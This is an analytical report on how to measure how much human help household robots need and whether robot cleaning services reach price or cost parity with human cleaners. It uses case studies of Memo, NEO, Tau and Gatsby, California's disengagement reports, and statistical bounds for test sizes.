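Remote advice should count as human help, though a maker might want to exclude it because the robot still makes every movement itself. A robot that stops until somebody identifies the sponge can't finish the job alone, and it couldn't get remote advice in a home with no internet connection.

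Customers' help is the easiest kind to miss because it costs the maker nothing and the company's servers may hold no record of it. Many people would also move a chair out of a struggling robot's way out of habit, without thinking of it as an intervention. The tester therefore has to ask customers beforehand to leave the robot alone, and use video to check whether they did. The test also needs a rule about talking to the robot, because human cleaners ask questions too. A sensible rule is that customers may say what they want ("the blue bowls go on the top shelf") but not how to do it ("pull the door harder").

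A supervisor who watches for an hour without intervening adds nothing to the intervention count, but the maker still pays for an hour of their attention, as Tau Robotics must for any operator behind its cleaning humanoid. A milestone should therefore state how many robots each supervisor watched.

Remote operators also produce training data. The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day making a pair of mechanical arms pour the same cup of coffee, for a company that charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for such data. The newspaper expects the robots now coming off production lines to need operators both to teach them movements and to help them when they get stuck. In a customer's home, one session can do both, so a maker could argue that its operator took over at the dishwasher to collect data and that the robot would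 have coped alone. Nobody can observe what the robot would have done without help, so the tester should presume that it needed any help it received during a visit.

### Two robots, four measures

Suppose two robots each clean 100 kitchens. Robot A is quick and takes half an hour per kitchen. It copes alone in 90 of them, but the other ten baffle it, and in each of those an operator takes over three times for five minutes. Robot B takes two hours per kitchen. It needs an operator in 40 kitchens, once in each, for 36 seconds. (Both robots are invented.)

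| Measure | Calculation | Robot A | Robot B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with no intervention | Untouched visits ÷ all visits | 90% | 60% | A |
| Interventions per visit | Interventions ÷ visits | 0.3 | 0.4 | A |
| Interventions per robot-hour | Interventions ÷ operating hours | 0.6 | 0.2 | B |
| Time under human control | Controlled time ÷ operating time | 5% | 0.2% | B |

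Robot B's maker could truthfully advertise that its robot works without remote control 99.8% of the time, even though the robot needed human help in two out of five kitchens.

Part of B's advantage comes from being slow. If it took four hours per kitchen and needed the same help, its interventions per hour and its share of time under human control would both halve. Waiting for an operator also lowers both figures, because a robot that stands idle for ten minutes adds ten minutes to its operating time but none to its time under human control. Counting time under human control from when the robot asks for help would stop these waits from lowering that share.

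The better measure depends on how the robot will be used. Someone who wants to leave it alone in the house should prefer A, which is much more likely to finish without anybody looking through its cameras. A company hiring operators might prefer B, which used 24 minutes of their time compared with A's 150. But the company would still have to keep people ready for B's 40 unpredictable calls, and pay an operator for a full hour even if they spent only 36 seconds of it helping.

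Interventions per visit can be misleading when the help is continuous. A robot that an operator controls from start to finish has had one intervention and scores 1.0, while a robot that needs three two-second nudges scores 3.0. Makers can also merge interventions. If an operator lets go of the controls for five seconds and then resumes, that could count as one intervention or two. The tester might count the two periods of control as one intervention unless the robot worked alone for at least a minute between them.

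The share of visits with no intervention is the best of the four measures for setting a household milestone's threshold. Working slowly or splitting the help into shorter pieces can't raise it, and combined with the acceptance standard it gives the autonomous completion rate. A two-second nudge counts the same as an hour of remote control, but publishing the other three measures beside it, with the kind of help in each case, mostly solves this.

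### Memo in twenty homes

Memo is a two-armed robot on wheels. According to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), the company Sunday put Memo in 20 homes it had never been in before, for several weeks in autumn 2026. The families came from the waiting list for Sunday's beta programme. Memo carried out 121 folding missions and handled 1,860 items of clothing. It worked without remote control for 99.8% of the task time, and the interventions in the other 0.2% averaged under three minutes. No robot had a hardware failure.

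These are good results to have from real families, and Sunday calls this the largest deployment of its kind. But Sunday doesn't report the number of interventions or the total hours, so an outsider can't work out how many missions Memo finished alone.

An average of "under three minutes" is consistent with very different numbers of interventions. If each of the 121 missions lasted an hour, 0.2% of the total time was roughly 14.5 minutes. That means at least five interventions if they averaged just under three minutes, about 15 if they averaged one minute, and about 87 if they averaged ten seconds.

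| Average intervention | Number of interventions | Untouched missions if each intervention fell in a different one | Untouched missions if all fell in the same one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 3 minutes | 5 | 96% | 99% |
| 1 minute | 15 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 87 | 28% | 99% |

The bottom row is unlikely, since a company whose operators needed only ten seconds would probably say so rather than "under three minutes". But 88% and 99% are both quite plausible, and only 99% would meet a milestone with a 90% threshold.

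The hour per mission is an assumption, and Sunday's earlier tests suggest a lower figure. Memo took an average of 2 minutes 19 seconds per successful fold in those tests. At that speed, 1,860 items take about 72 hours, or 36 minutes per mission. The controlled time then falls to under nine minutes, which means at least three interventions, or about nine if they lasted a minute each. Sorting the clothes into piles and moving around the house would add some time. The 99.8% figure is also rounded, so the true value could be anything from 99.75% to 99.85%. With hour-long missions, that range puts the controlled time between 11 and 18 minutes.

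Remote control also covers only two of the six kinds of help, so the 99.8% figure doesn't account for a parent who puts a fallen sleeve back on the bed, or an employee who watches the cameras without touching the controls. Sunday could settle most of this by also publishing the number of missions in which nobody helped Memo in any way.

The beta figure and Sunday's July 2026 claim that Memo folds laundry with 99.1% success measure different things, so they can't be read together as steady progress. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports success per garment. Of Memo's 785 attempts, 778 ended with the garment folded and on the stack. Two annotators checked each attempt against rules that Sunday had fixed beforehand. The beta's unit was a minute of working time, and its figures include no success rate. The 1,860 items are clothes that Memo *handled*, so some of them may not have been folded.

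The July figure can give a rough idea of what to expect from a mission. At 1,860 items in 121 missions, an average load had about 15 garments. If each fold succeeded independently 99.1% of the time, Memo would get through the whole load without a failed fold about 87% of the time, so around 16 of the 121 loads would contain at least one. A family would probably refold that shirt themselves, which takes a few seconds and adds nothing to the time under remote control. (Real loads also contain socks and underwear, which Sunday left out of the July test because people normally pair or sort them.)

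A smaller uncertainty in the July test is how Sunday counted attempts with human help. Sunday counts an attempt as successful if Memo folded and stacked the garment autonomously, so a helped attempt should be a failure. But it also describes all 785 as "autonomous attempts", so helped attempts might have been left out of the total. If Sunday had excluded seven helped attempts, for example, counting them as failures would lower the success rate only from 99.1% to 98.2%, but it would double the number of failures. Sunday's format is better than most, but anyone who copies it should add a line for attempts that people interrupted.

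Memo's software also changed during the beta. 周 says that Sunday updated it about once a week but did no extra training for individual homes. The 99.8% is therefore an average over several versions. At most 20 of the 121 missions were first visits, because the beta covered only 20 homes. The rest took place in homes where Memo had already worked, so even a complete count of interventions would mostly describe its performance in familiar homes.

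### NEO and its experts

1X, the maker of NEO, is open about using people, but its wording makes the amount of help hard to judge. According to its product page, *NEO*, the robot "works autonomously by default", and for a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule an employee called a 1X Expert. The page describes the Expert's job in one passage as to "guide" NEO and in another as to "remotely supervise its actions". SMARTmania explains that the Expert sees through the cameras in NEO's head and steers its movements with a virtual-reality headset. That is teleoperation, whereas "supervise" normally means watching and "guide" might mean giving advice.

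According to SMARTmania, NEO's human operator, called an Expert, can connect only after the owner has booked a session and then let the Expert in by voice or phone. Light rings where NEO's ears would be change colour for as long as the Expert is connected. 1X meant the lights for privacy, but a tester could also film them with a camera in the corner of the room to record when human control began and ended, then compare those times with the company's logs.

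Owners can also pilot NEO themselves with an app and a headset. If an owner at the office steers the robot to let the dog out, the task can't count as an autonomous completion, even if no 1X employee helped, because the owner controlled the robot.

Booked sessions can also inflate NEO's reported success rate. Owners will presumably give NEO the chores it can do and book Experts for the rest. If 1X then reported NEO's unaided success rate on only the chores left to it, the rate could be excellent while people did all the difficult work. The tester should count every chore that owners requested, including those that went straight to an Expert.

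Independent evidence about NEO's autonomy comes mainly from the Wall Street Journal's visit in October 2025, when an operator controlled the robot throughout. *Not even blue-collar jobs are safe from automation* (Coacci, 2025) recounts that the reporter, Joanna Stern, had NEO fetch water from the fridge, load the dishwasher and fold a sweater. Fetching the water took over a minute, folding the sweater took two, and NEO nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. By the four measures, the share of untouched jobs was zero and the time under human control was 100%, but interventions per visit would be only 1.0 because the operator's control counts as one continuous intervention.

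Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) calls the product a scam and predicts that 1X will never achieve useful autonomy with it. "Scam" seems too strong for a company that told both its customers and a newspaper about the operators. Tesla was less forthcoming in October 2024, when people partly controlled the Optimus robots that served drinks at its event and Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. The blog's criticism that NEO was slow and clumsy even with a human in control holds up better. Human help doesn't guarantee a finished job. NEO's body or controls may also have been limiting it, and better AI would fix only some of that.

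The sweater took about as long as Memo's average fold, incidentally, and Memo did its folding alone.

Changes since then are harder to establish. In January 2026, 1X announced a new AI model that one of its researchers, Daniel Ho, said can turn "any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". An action is much less than a chore, and the statement would be true even if the robot's actions failed. By October, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still described a product on pre-order with basic autonomy and remote Experts for anything complicated. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*, from December, says that NEO attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a headset controls it. The magazine doesn't describe a new test of NEO, though, so this may partly reflect the 2025 visit. A few weeks of logs from ordinary owners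 would be far better evidence than these descriptions.

BGR reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, like 1X, relies on operators and has told its customers to expect teleoperation for most tasks. Some companies are trying to build robots that don't need operators. The French start-up Gobano has built a towel-folding robot for industrial laundries. When the robot fails to fold a towel, it puts the towel back on the pile and tries again later. Popular Science reports a 99.5% success rate over an 18-hour shift, at 68% of a human worker's output. Deferring hard items is a good way to avoid calling for help, provided the robot eventually finishes them. A tester should check what is left on the pile at the end of the shift, because if an employee has to fold those towels, the robot has only postponed the intervention.

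### What California learned from counting takeovers

Developers of driverless cars have already had to count human help. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing autonomous cars on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year, and published the first reports in January 2016. Under the state's rules, a disengagement was a deactivation of autonomous mode either because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control.

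"Required" is difficult to apply because test drivers took over for many reasons, and each company decided which takeovers had been necessary. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. After its drivers took control, Google replayed the situation in a simulator to see what the car would have done, and used the result to decide whether to report the takeover. That is a reasonable way to study safety, but it made the published number depend on Google's own simulator.

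Apple's report for the year to November 2018 shows how much the interpretation could matter. Apple at first counted essentially every takeover and recorded about three per mile. From July it counted only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and recorded 28 in about 56,000 miles. That is one every 2,000 miles, a rate about 6,000 times lower, and improvements to the cars over a summer can't explain the whole drop.

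Journalists ranked the companies even though they also drove on different roads. A mile of San Francisco traffic contains many more chances to go wrong than a mile of suburban highway, but both counted the same in the headline rate. The reports covered only testing, so they left out miles that a company drove as a licensed commercial service.

Kyle Vogt, then at Cruise, criticised the practice in his 2020 essay *The Disengagement Myth*. He pointed out that test drivers often take over when the car has made no error, out of caution or courtesy to other road users. A company could improve its number by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, but this would make testing more dangerous. Operators of household robots face the same temptation. An operator who sees a wine glass sliding towards the edge of the worktop should grab it, even though this counts against the visit. Counting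 serious damage as a failure too removes most of the incentive to let the glass fall.

Disengagement reports also omit the kind of help that matters most once nobody sits behind the wheel. For example, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker about how to get around a blocked lane. The worker looks through the car's cameras and suggests an answer, but the car's software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. This help, called remote advice in the terms used for household robots, isn't reported as a disengagement because autonomous mode never switches off.

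In November 2023, Cruise gave two figures for such help that are compatible but give very different impressions. Vogt said that people remotely assisted its cars 2–4% of the time, and the company also confirmed that a car requested assistance about every four to five miles. At an average of 12 miles an hour, a request every 4.5 miles is one about every 22 minutes, and 3% of that time is about 40 seconds of help per request. Cruise's cars were therefore rather like Robot B, with help that was brief but frequent enough that many passengers would have had some on an ordinary trip.

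Regulators and companies still don't publish data on remote assistance that would let outsiders compare firms. The federal road safety agency requires companies to report crashes but doesn't require regular counts of requests for help. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. That is one worker for about every 43 cars, too few to drive the whole fleet remotely all the time. Staffing alone doesn't determine the number of requests, because 70 people could handle a few long ones or many short ones. Markey had also asked Waymo and its competitors how often their cars needed help, and they declined to say.

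California's DMV proposed in April 2025 to replace the disengagement report with reports of specific events, including system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The change is sensible because a stuck car is visible from the street, and counting it doesn't depend on the company's view of what a driver was required to do. A household milestone could similarly count every visit in which the robot stands still for more than two minutes mid-job. This would catch a robot whose operators are too busy to answer. Otherwise, that robot would seem to need less help than one whose operators respond at once.

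## Testing price parity with human cleaners

Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to homes in San Francisco in late July 2026, at $30 an hour. Human cleaners there charge an average of $85 an hour, according to figures from the home services site Angi cited in Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*. The robot's hourly price is about a third of that, but it is slower than a human cleaner, a remote operator controls it, and $30 an hour may not cover what Tau spends on the visit.

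### Price, cost and ownership

The customer's price is what a household pays for an accepted job, including any tax, fee or tip. The provider's cost is what the company spends to get that job accepted, including the cost of failed visits. Someone who buys or rents a robot has a different bill: the purchase price or rent, repairs, electricity and the time spent looking after the machine.

Price parity means that an accepted robot visit costs the customer no more than the same job done by a paid human. A company can reach it by charging less than its costs. For example, China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that the Wuhan company GigaAI planned to put 100 humanoids in ordinary households for a free trial. Any job a household accepted in that trial would meet the definition of parity because the customer would pay nothing.

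Forecasters who care about the technology therefore need a second test, cost parity, which requires that the provider's cost per accepted job be no higher than the human cleaner's price. A company that passes could charge what cleaners charge without losing money on its visits.

Human prices can be subsidised too. Asimov's sensor-wearing cleaners cost from $10 an hour after a free first visit, according to the Hindustan Times. Almost any robot would look expensive by comparison, so the human benchmark should exclude cleaners whose employer mainly wants the data they collect.

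### Why the hourly price misleads

Angi puts the average standard clean in San Francisco at about $150, which buys roughly an hour and three-quarters of a person's work at $85 an hour. The same money would buy five hours of Tau's robot at $30 an hour. The robot is therefore cheaper per job only if it takes less than about 2.8 times as long as a person. Using Epoch AI's figure of 3 to 10 times slower than a person, the robot's clean would cost between $159 and $529.

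These calculations assume that the customer could book the robot for as long as the job takes. Tau limited its early sessions to one hour, so it sold an hour of robot work, whether or not the job was finished.

Failed visits also make the hourly price differ from the price of a clean home. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises what happened when the magazine's reporter booked Tau without at first disclosing that they were a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. It waived the fee, absorbing the cost of the failed visit, and offered another. The second visit went more smoothly, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

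A price comparison can also miss the customer's time. Tau requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. That is a minor nuisance for one hour, but a five-hour clean would take up most of a working day. People often leave a trusted human cleaner alone in the house, so a fair comparison should at least report how many hours the customer must be home for each option.

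### Which human

The human price should come from the same city, cover the same job, and include everything the household pays. A 15% tip raises the price of a $150 clean to $172.50, and a US household that directly employs a cleaner owes payroll taxes of 7.65% once the cleaner's annual pay passes a threshold. Agencies usually charge more than self-employed cleaners, partly because they handle insurance and find a replacement when a cleaner is ill.

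Official wages are easy to check, but they measure something else. San Francisco set its minimum wage at $19.18 an hour from July 2025 and adjusts it every July. The difference between that and Angi's $85 has to cover travel between homes, supplies, insurance, unpaid hours and any agency's share, as well as higher pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a yearly wage estimate for maids and housekeeping cleaners in each metropolitan area, but its survey includes hotel staff and leaves out both the self-employed and cleaners whom households employ directly. A milestone that compared a robot's price with either wage would set far too hard a test. (Wages are more useful for estimating the cost of remote operators.)

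Average market prices are also an imperfect benchmark because they may cover different work from the robot's. Angi's figures vary with the number and size of bedrooms and bathrooms, how often the cleaner comes, and extras such as windows and laundry. Tau's robots don't do outdoor work or jobs involving ladders, biohazards, medication or cash. One customer told Reuters that the robot was fairly good at spraying and wiping a surface but less effective on the bathtub. If a human cleaner's quote includes scrubbing the bathtub, the robot must scrub it to the same standard for the prices to be comparable.

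The tester could avoid most of this by asking for quotes in the test homes. Three local cleaners, including at least one agency and one self-employed person, would each quote an all-in price for meeting the written acceptance standard, and the tester would use the middle price. If human cleaners charge extra for return visits, the tester should add those charges, since the robot's price per accepted job includes return visits.

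People who rarely or never hire a cleaner may also buy at a price other than parity. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said that many of the first customers hadn't previously had a house cleaner, or hadn't used one often, according to *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (Stone, 2026). They are comparing $30 with doing the work themselves or leaving the floor dirty. A robot could therefore sell well before it reaches parity, or reach parity and take little work from cleaners.

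### The cost of an accepted job

The provider's cost per accepted job, *C*, is:

*C* = (*R* + *O* + *T* + *D*) / *a*

For one visit, *R* is the cost of the robot's time, *O* is the cost of the operator's time, *T* is the cost of travel and *D* is the average cost of damage. The share of visits that customers accept is *a*. If customers accept 80%, then 100 visits produce 80 accepted jobs, so the cost per accepted job is 1.25 times the cost per visit.

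The following case is invented, apart from the robot's cost. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that Tau's robots cost $50,000 each to make. Suppose one works six hours a day, 250 days a year, for three years. Spread over those 4,500 hours, its cost is $11.11 an hour. Suppose also that a job takes the robot six hours, an operator costs $25 an hour, travel costs $20, and nothing gets broken.

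| | One operator per robot | One operator per ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, six hours | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| Operator | $150.00 | $15.00 |
| Travel | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Damage | $0 | $0 |
| Cost per visit | $236.67 | $101.67 |
| Cost per accepted job, at 80% | $296 | $127 |

A clean by a robot with its own operator costs nearly twice as much as Angi's $150 human clean. The robot first becomes cheaper when five robots share an operator, at $146 per clean. With ten robots per operator, it is about 15% cheaper than the human.

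Removing the operator altogether would lower the cost only from $127 to $108, so most of the saving comes well before the robot is fully autonomous. A company could reach cost parity with robots that still need help on every visit, so a milestone needs a limit on human intervention as well as a price.

Speed matters almost as much as staffing. This table changes only the length of the job, and counts Angi's average clean as an hour and three-quarters of human work:

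| Robot's time | Compared with a person | One operator per robot | One operator per ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.1 times as long | $115 | $59 |
| 4 hours | 2.3 times | $206 | $93 |
| 6 hours | 3.4 times | $296 | $127 |
| 8 hours | 4.5 times | $386 | $161 |
| 12 hours | 6.8 times | $567 | $229 |

The robot's cost reaches $150 after about 2.8 hours with a full-time operator, and after about 7.3 hours with a tenth of an operator's time. On these assumptions, a robot in Epoch AI's range of 3 to 10 times slower than a person can't reach cost parity if it needs a full-time operator. If it shares an operator, it can reach parity only near the fast end of that range.

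The ten-robot column is probably too favorable to the robot. An operator who looks after ten robots will notice fewer mistakes, so customers may accept fewer jobs. If acceptance fell from 80% to 60%, a six-hour job would cost $169, and the robot would again cost more than the human. Robots may also need help at the same time. If each of ten robots needs an operator 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need one at once about 9% of the time. At least one robot then has to wait, and its job takes longer.

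A company that gets only 2,250 hours of work out of each robot, because bookings are scarce or the motors wear out, pays $210 per accepted job even with the shared operator. The $20 for travel might just cover a robot that fits in a shared van. If a driver has to deliver the robot, help it up the stairs and collect it later, $60 seems more realistic, which adds $50 to the cost of each accepted job.

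The case also leaves out repairs, electricity, insurance, storage, office staff and the cost of developing the AI. A full account should include at least the first four, since they grow with the number of visits. It should include development costs if the forecaster wants to know whether the company will make a profit, but spreading them over a few hundred early visits would make any new service look far too expensive.

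### When a failed visit would fail again

The formula assumes that the company repeats failed visits and that each repeat has the same chance of success. With 80% acceptance, the expected number of visits is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25.

That assumption is reasonable if visits fail by chance, such as when the internet connection drops, but not if they fail because of the home itself. Suppose the robot always succeeds in 80% of homes and never in the other 20%, where it can't open the dishwasher. The acceptance rate for first visits is still 80%, but every repeat visit fails. A company that tried each failed home once more would pay for 1.2 visits per household and get 0.8 accepted jobs, or 1.5 visits per accepted job. The cost would rise from $127 to $152.50 with the shared operator, and from $296 to $355 with one operator per robot.

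A sensible company would send a person after the first failure instead of repeating the robot visit. If that person charges $150 and always succeeds, the average cost per completed job is $101.67 plus a fifth of $150, or about $132. With one operator per robot, the average is about $267, which is still less than the $296 that repeated robot visits would cost even under the formula's more favorable assumption. Every kitchen would be cleaned, but the jobs that people finished would not count as accepted robot visits.

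The tester can find out which assumption is closer to the truth by publishing the acceptance rate for repeat visits separately. If that rate is far below the rate for first visits, the formula underestimates the cost for a company that keeps trying.

### What the services of 2026 charge

Tau's published prices differ partly because customers can book one robot or two. In its first weeks, Tau charged $30 for an hour with one robot and $60 for an hour with two, according to Min's *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*. Newsroom America reported that by November Tau was charging $60 for a weekly clean with two robots or $100 for a one-time visit. If the weekly clean still lasts an hour, weekly customers pay the same $30 per robot-hour as before.

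The human labour behind that price is easier to establish than it is for most home robots. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes Tau's website: "One trained operator controls the robot during your visit". Koch says the operator and AI share control, and his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl says the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help.

Tau's price very probably doesn't cover its costs, though an outsider can only estimate them. On the assumptions used above, an hour's visit by one robot costs $11 for the robot, $25 for the operator and $20 for travel, a total of $56 against a price of $30. Two robots that share the trip cost about $92, so Tau would lose $32 on a weekly clean and make $8 on a one-time visit, if the customer accepts the result. But these estimates spread the cost of each robot over 4,500 hours, and Tau had completed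 only a couple of hundred cleanings by November. Even at $100 each, 200 cleanings would have brought in $20,000, less than half the cost of building one robot.

A loss on each visit may still be a good investment for Tau. Its website calls the video from customers' homes "the training data", and customers can't opt out of the recording. Recordings of remotely controlled robot arms can sell for up to $1,000 an hour, so an hour of footage from a real home could be worth more to Tau than the $30. A calculation of cost parity should leave out the data's value, because that value will presumably fall once the robots have learned the job.

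CBS News reports that Tau hopes to do 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027 and to phase out its remote technicians around 2028 or 2029. If each cleaning used two robots for an hour, with an operator for each, Tau would need 50 operators working 40 hours a week. At $25 an hour, they would cost $50,000 a week, while the cleanings would bring in $60,000 at Tau's regular price. Tau therefore has a strong reason to start sharing operators between robots long before 2028.

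Gatsby, another San Francisco start-up, charges much more. According to Fast Company, it sent a humanoid to its first customer on 14 May 2026 for a flat $150, and a person can take over remotely for the harder jobs. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that the robot spent about three hours in the apartment. Gatsby accepts no tips. By the company's own estimate, a typical human clean in the city costs $150 to $300, which would place its price at parity or better, but the top of that range is twice Angi's average.

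Gatsby's price is closer than Tau's to what such a visit might cost. Three hours with a full-time operator come to $128 on the same assumptions, or $160 per accepted job at 80% acceptance. Gatsby's flat fee complicates the comparison with human cleaners because it could be a bargain for a three-bedroom apartment and poor value for a studio. According to Fox News, Gatsby picked its first customer at random from its waiting list. That is better than picking a friend, but one cleaning isn't enough to estimate an acceptance rate.

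In March 2026, the robot maker X Square and the home services platform 58.com launched a cleaning service in China that looks like exact price parity. A robot and a human cleaner visit for three hours for the same price as human-only cleaning, according to People's Daily Online's *Human-robot cleaning service enters over 100 homes in China*. Xinhua's *Chinese companies roll out human-robot home cleaning services* (2026) gives that price as 149 yuan, or about $22, and reports that an engineer also attends the visits.

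*I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, in The Straits Times, describes a Shenzhen correspondent's trial of a robot alongside a housekeeper. The robot straightened chairs, put away shoes and folded four pieces of clothing, taking nearly nine minutes each on a cardigan and a pair of trousers. It left crumbs on the table and couldn't get a full bag out of the bin. An engineer removed the bag, helped the robot over the threshold and twice fixed a loose wire. The housekeeper cleaned the rest of the flat, including the kitchen and toilet, then wiped the surfaces the robot had missed.

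We can therefore learn very little about the robot from the price, since the customer would have got most of the same result for 149 yuan without it. In a more favourable account, People's Daily Online says that a 130-square-metre home took three hours to clean with the robot's help and would normally take four to five. At about 50 yuan an hour, that would save the customer 50 to 100 yuan. But if a cleaner and an engineer each spend three hours in the flat, the job takes six hours of human labour, which is more than the cleaner would have needed alone.

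X Square gets data in return. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* describes such services as largely a way to gather data, and reports that about 200 households had booked X Square's.

Low wages also make cost parity much harder in Shenzhen than in San Francisco. The average price of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, according to the Hindustan Times. Spread over 4,500 hours, that is 37 yuan an hour, while a cleaner costs about 50. A robot at that price would have to work at roughly three-quarters of human speed to match the cleaner, even with no spending on operators, engineers, travel, damage or failed visits. It could be several times slower than a human and still compete with cleaners who charge $85 an hour. A price-parity milestone therefore has to name the city, and robots will probably reach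 parity first in an expensive one.

### When the household owns the robot

A robot's owner doesn't pay for its travel and can let it work slowly all day. NEO rents for $499 a month with a six-month minimum and runs for four hours on a charge, according to Merritt (2026). Asplund compares NEO's price with $10,000 to $12,000 a year for a human housekeeper, so the $5,988 annual rent looks 40% to 50% cheaper.

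The saving depends on how much of the housekeeper's work NEO replaces. The rent is about $115 a week, and Asplund's housekeeper costs $180 to $240 a week, so renting breaks even only if the robot cuts the housekeeper's bill by 48% to 64%. A robot that folds the laundry and waters the plants probably won't save that much, because somebody still has to clean the bathroom. Asplund accepts this, since the comparison is meant to hold only as the robot approaches human performance.

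Buying NEO for $20,000 becomes cheaper than renting it after about 40 months, ignoring repairs and resale value. That is a long time to keep a first-generation robot when prices are falling. GigaAI, for instance, plans to sell its home robot for about $15,000 from June 2027, according to Fast Company.

The purchase price of a robot can also hide the cost of remote help. Weave Robotics sells a home robot called Isaac 0 for $7,999, and remote specialists step in for five to ten seconds when it gets stuck. Sacra's *Hidden Labor Costs at Weave Robotics* warns that every new robot adds to the company's labour costs if those interventions stay frequent. Ten seconds of a $25-an-hour operator's time costs about 7 cents, but a robot that needed 100 interventions a day would use about $2,500 of labour a year, nearly a third of its purchase price. Keeping operators ready between calls would cost more.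 The owner may pay nothing extra at first, but a company that can't reduce the help its robots need will have to raise its fees, limit the help or lose money. A claim that owning a robot is cheaper than hiring a cleaner should therefore state how many years of remote help the price includes.

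## How many homes and visits the test needs

Suppose a robot visits 20 unseen homes and customers accept 19 of the jobs. Its success rate in the test is 95%, but its true rate, the share of jobs customers would accept over a very long run of such visits, could easily be lower. A robot with a true rate of 90% would get at least 19 out of 20 about 39% of the time, and even one with a true rate of 80% would do so about 7% of the time.

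The tester reports a lower confidence bound to show how low the true success rate could plausibly be. The bound is the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen only 5% of the time. For 19 successes out of 20, it is 78.4%.

This is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) lower bound. It assumes that every visit has the same chance of success and that no visit affects another. "95% confidence" describes the method rather than the particular robot. Over many tests, the method would set the bound above the true rate at most 5% of the time. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this bound as a safe default for success-or-failure results because its guarantee holds for any number of trials. Approximations based on the bell curve can be too optimistic.

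| Accepted visits | Observed rate | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 78.4% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89.8% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.7% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.7% |

If a robot scores exactly 95% in the test, the lower bound on its true rate stays below 95%, however long the test. To show a true rate above 95%, the robot has to score above 95%.

Most robot tests are near the top of this table. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting, because people have to reset the scene each time. With ten trials, according to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), nine successes are compatible with a true rate from 60% to 98%, and ten successes with anything above 72%. Those figures are from two-sided Wilson intervals, whereas the exact one-sided bound for ten out of ten is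 74%. The gap is small, but it could decide whether a robot passes, so the milestone should specify its formula.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies a bound of this kind to a robot that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. In one new setting the robot succeeded 38 times out of 50, which gave a lower bound of 64.1%. In another, with a second red object in view, it succeeded 4 times out of 50, for a bound of 3.5%. A bound therefore covers only the conditions that the tester sampled. The paper's method also adds a random number to the count of successes, which raises the bound slightly but means that two auditors with the same 38 successes could report different bounds. The ordinary exact bound for that result is 64.0%, so using it for a public milestone would lower the bound by only about 0.1 percentage points.

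### The zero-failure rule

The calculation is much shorter when every visit succeeds. A robot with true rate *p* succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(0.05), so:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(threshold)

For a 95% threshold, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the robot needs 59 successes in a row. Each failure makes the test longer:

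| Threshold | Visits with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a column before the first visit. Someone who plans 59 visits, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93 raises its error rate above 5%.

The same formula gives the number of visits needed to show that serious accidents are rare. For small accident rates, that number is roughly three divided by the rate. Showing that a robot causes a fire or flood on fewer than one visit in 1,000 takes about 3,000 visits without a fire or flood. Corso's standard of 99.999% would take about 300,000, which is more than 160 years of work for a household that gives its robot five chores a day. Only records from a large fleet could supply that many.

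### Good robots that fail

The rules so far make it unlikely that a bad robot will pass by luck, but they can also fail a good one. A robot with a true success rate of 97% should pass a 95% threshold. Its chance of 59 straight successes is only 0.97⁵⁹, or about 17%, so it would fail the test about five times out of six.

A longer test with some failures allowed is fairer. Each of these tests passes a robot with a true rate of 95% or less at most 5% of the time:

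| Visits | Failures allowed | Chance that a 97% robot passes | Chance that a 99% robot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 23% | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 37% | 96% |
| 311 | 9 | 54% | Over 99% |
| 630 | 22 | 80% | Over 99% |

The 97% robot needs so many visits because its success rate is only two points above the threshold. Halving that gap roughly quadruples the number of visits. A robot with a true success rate of 99% needs only 181.

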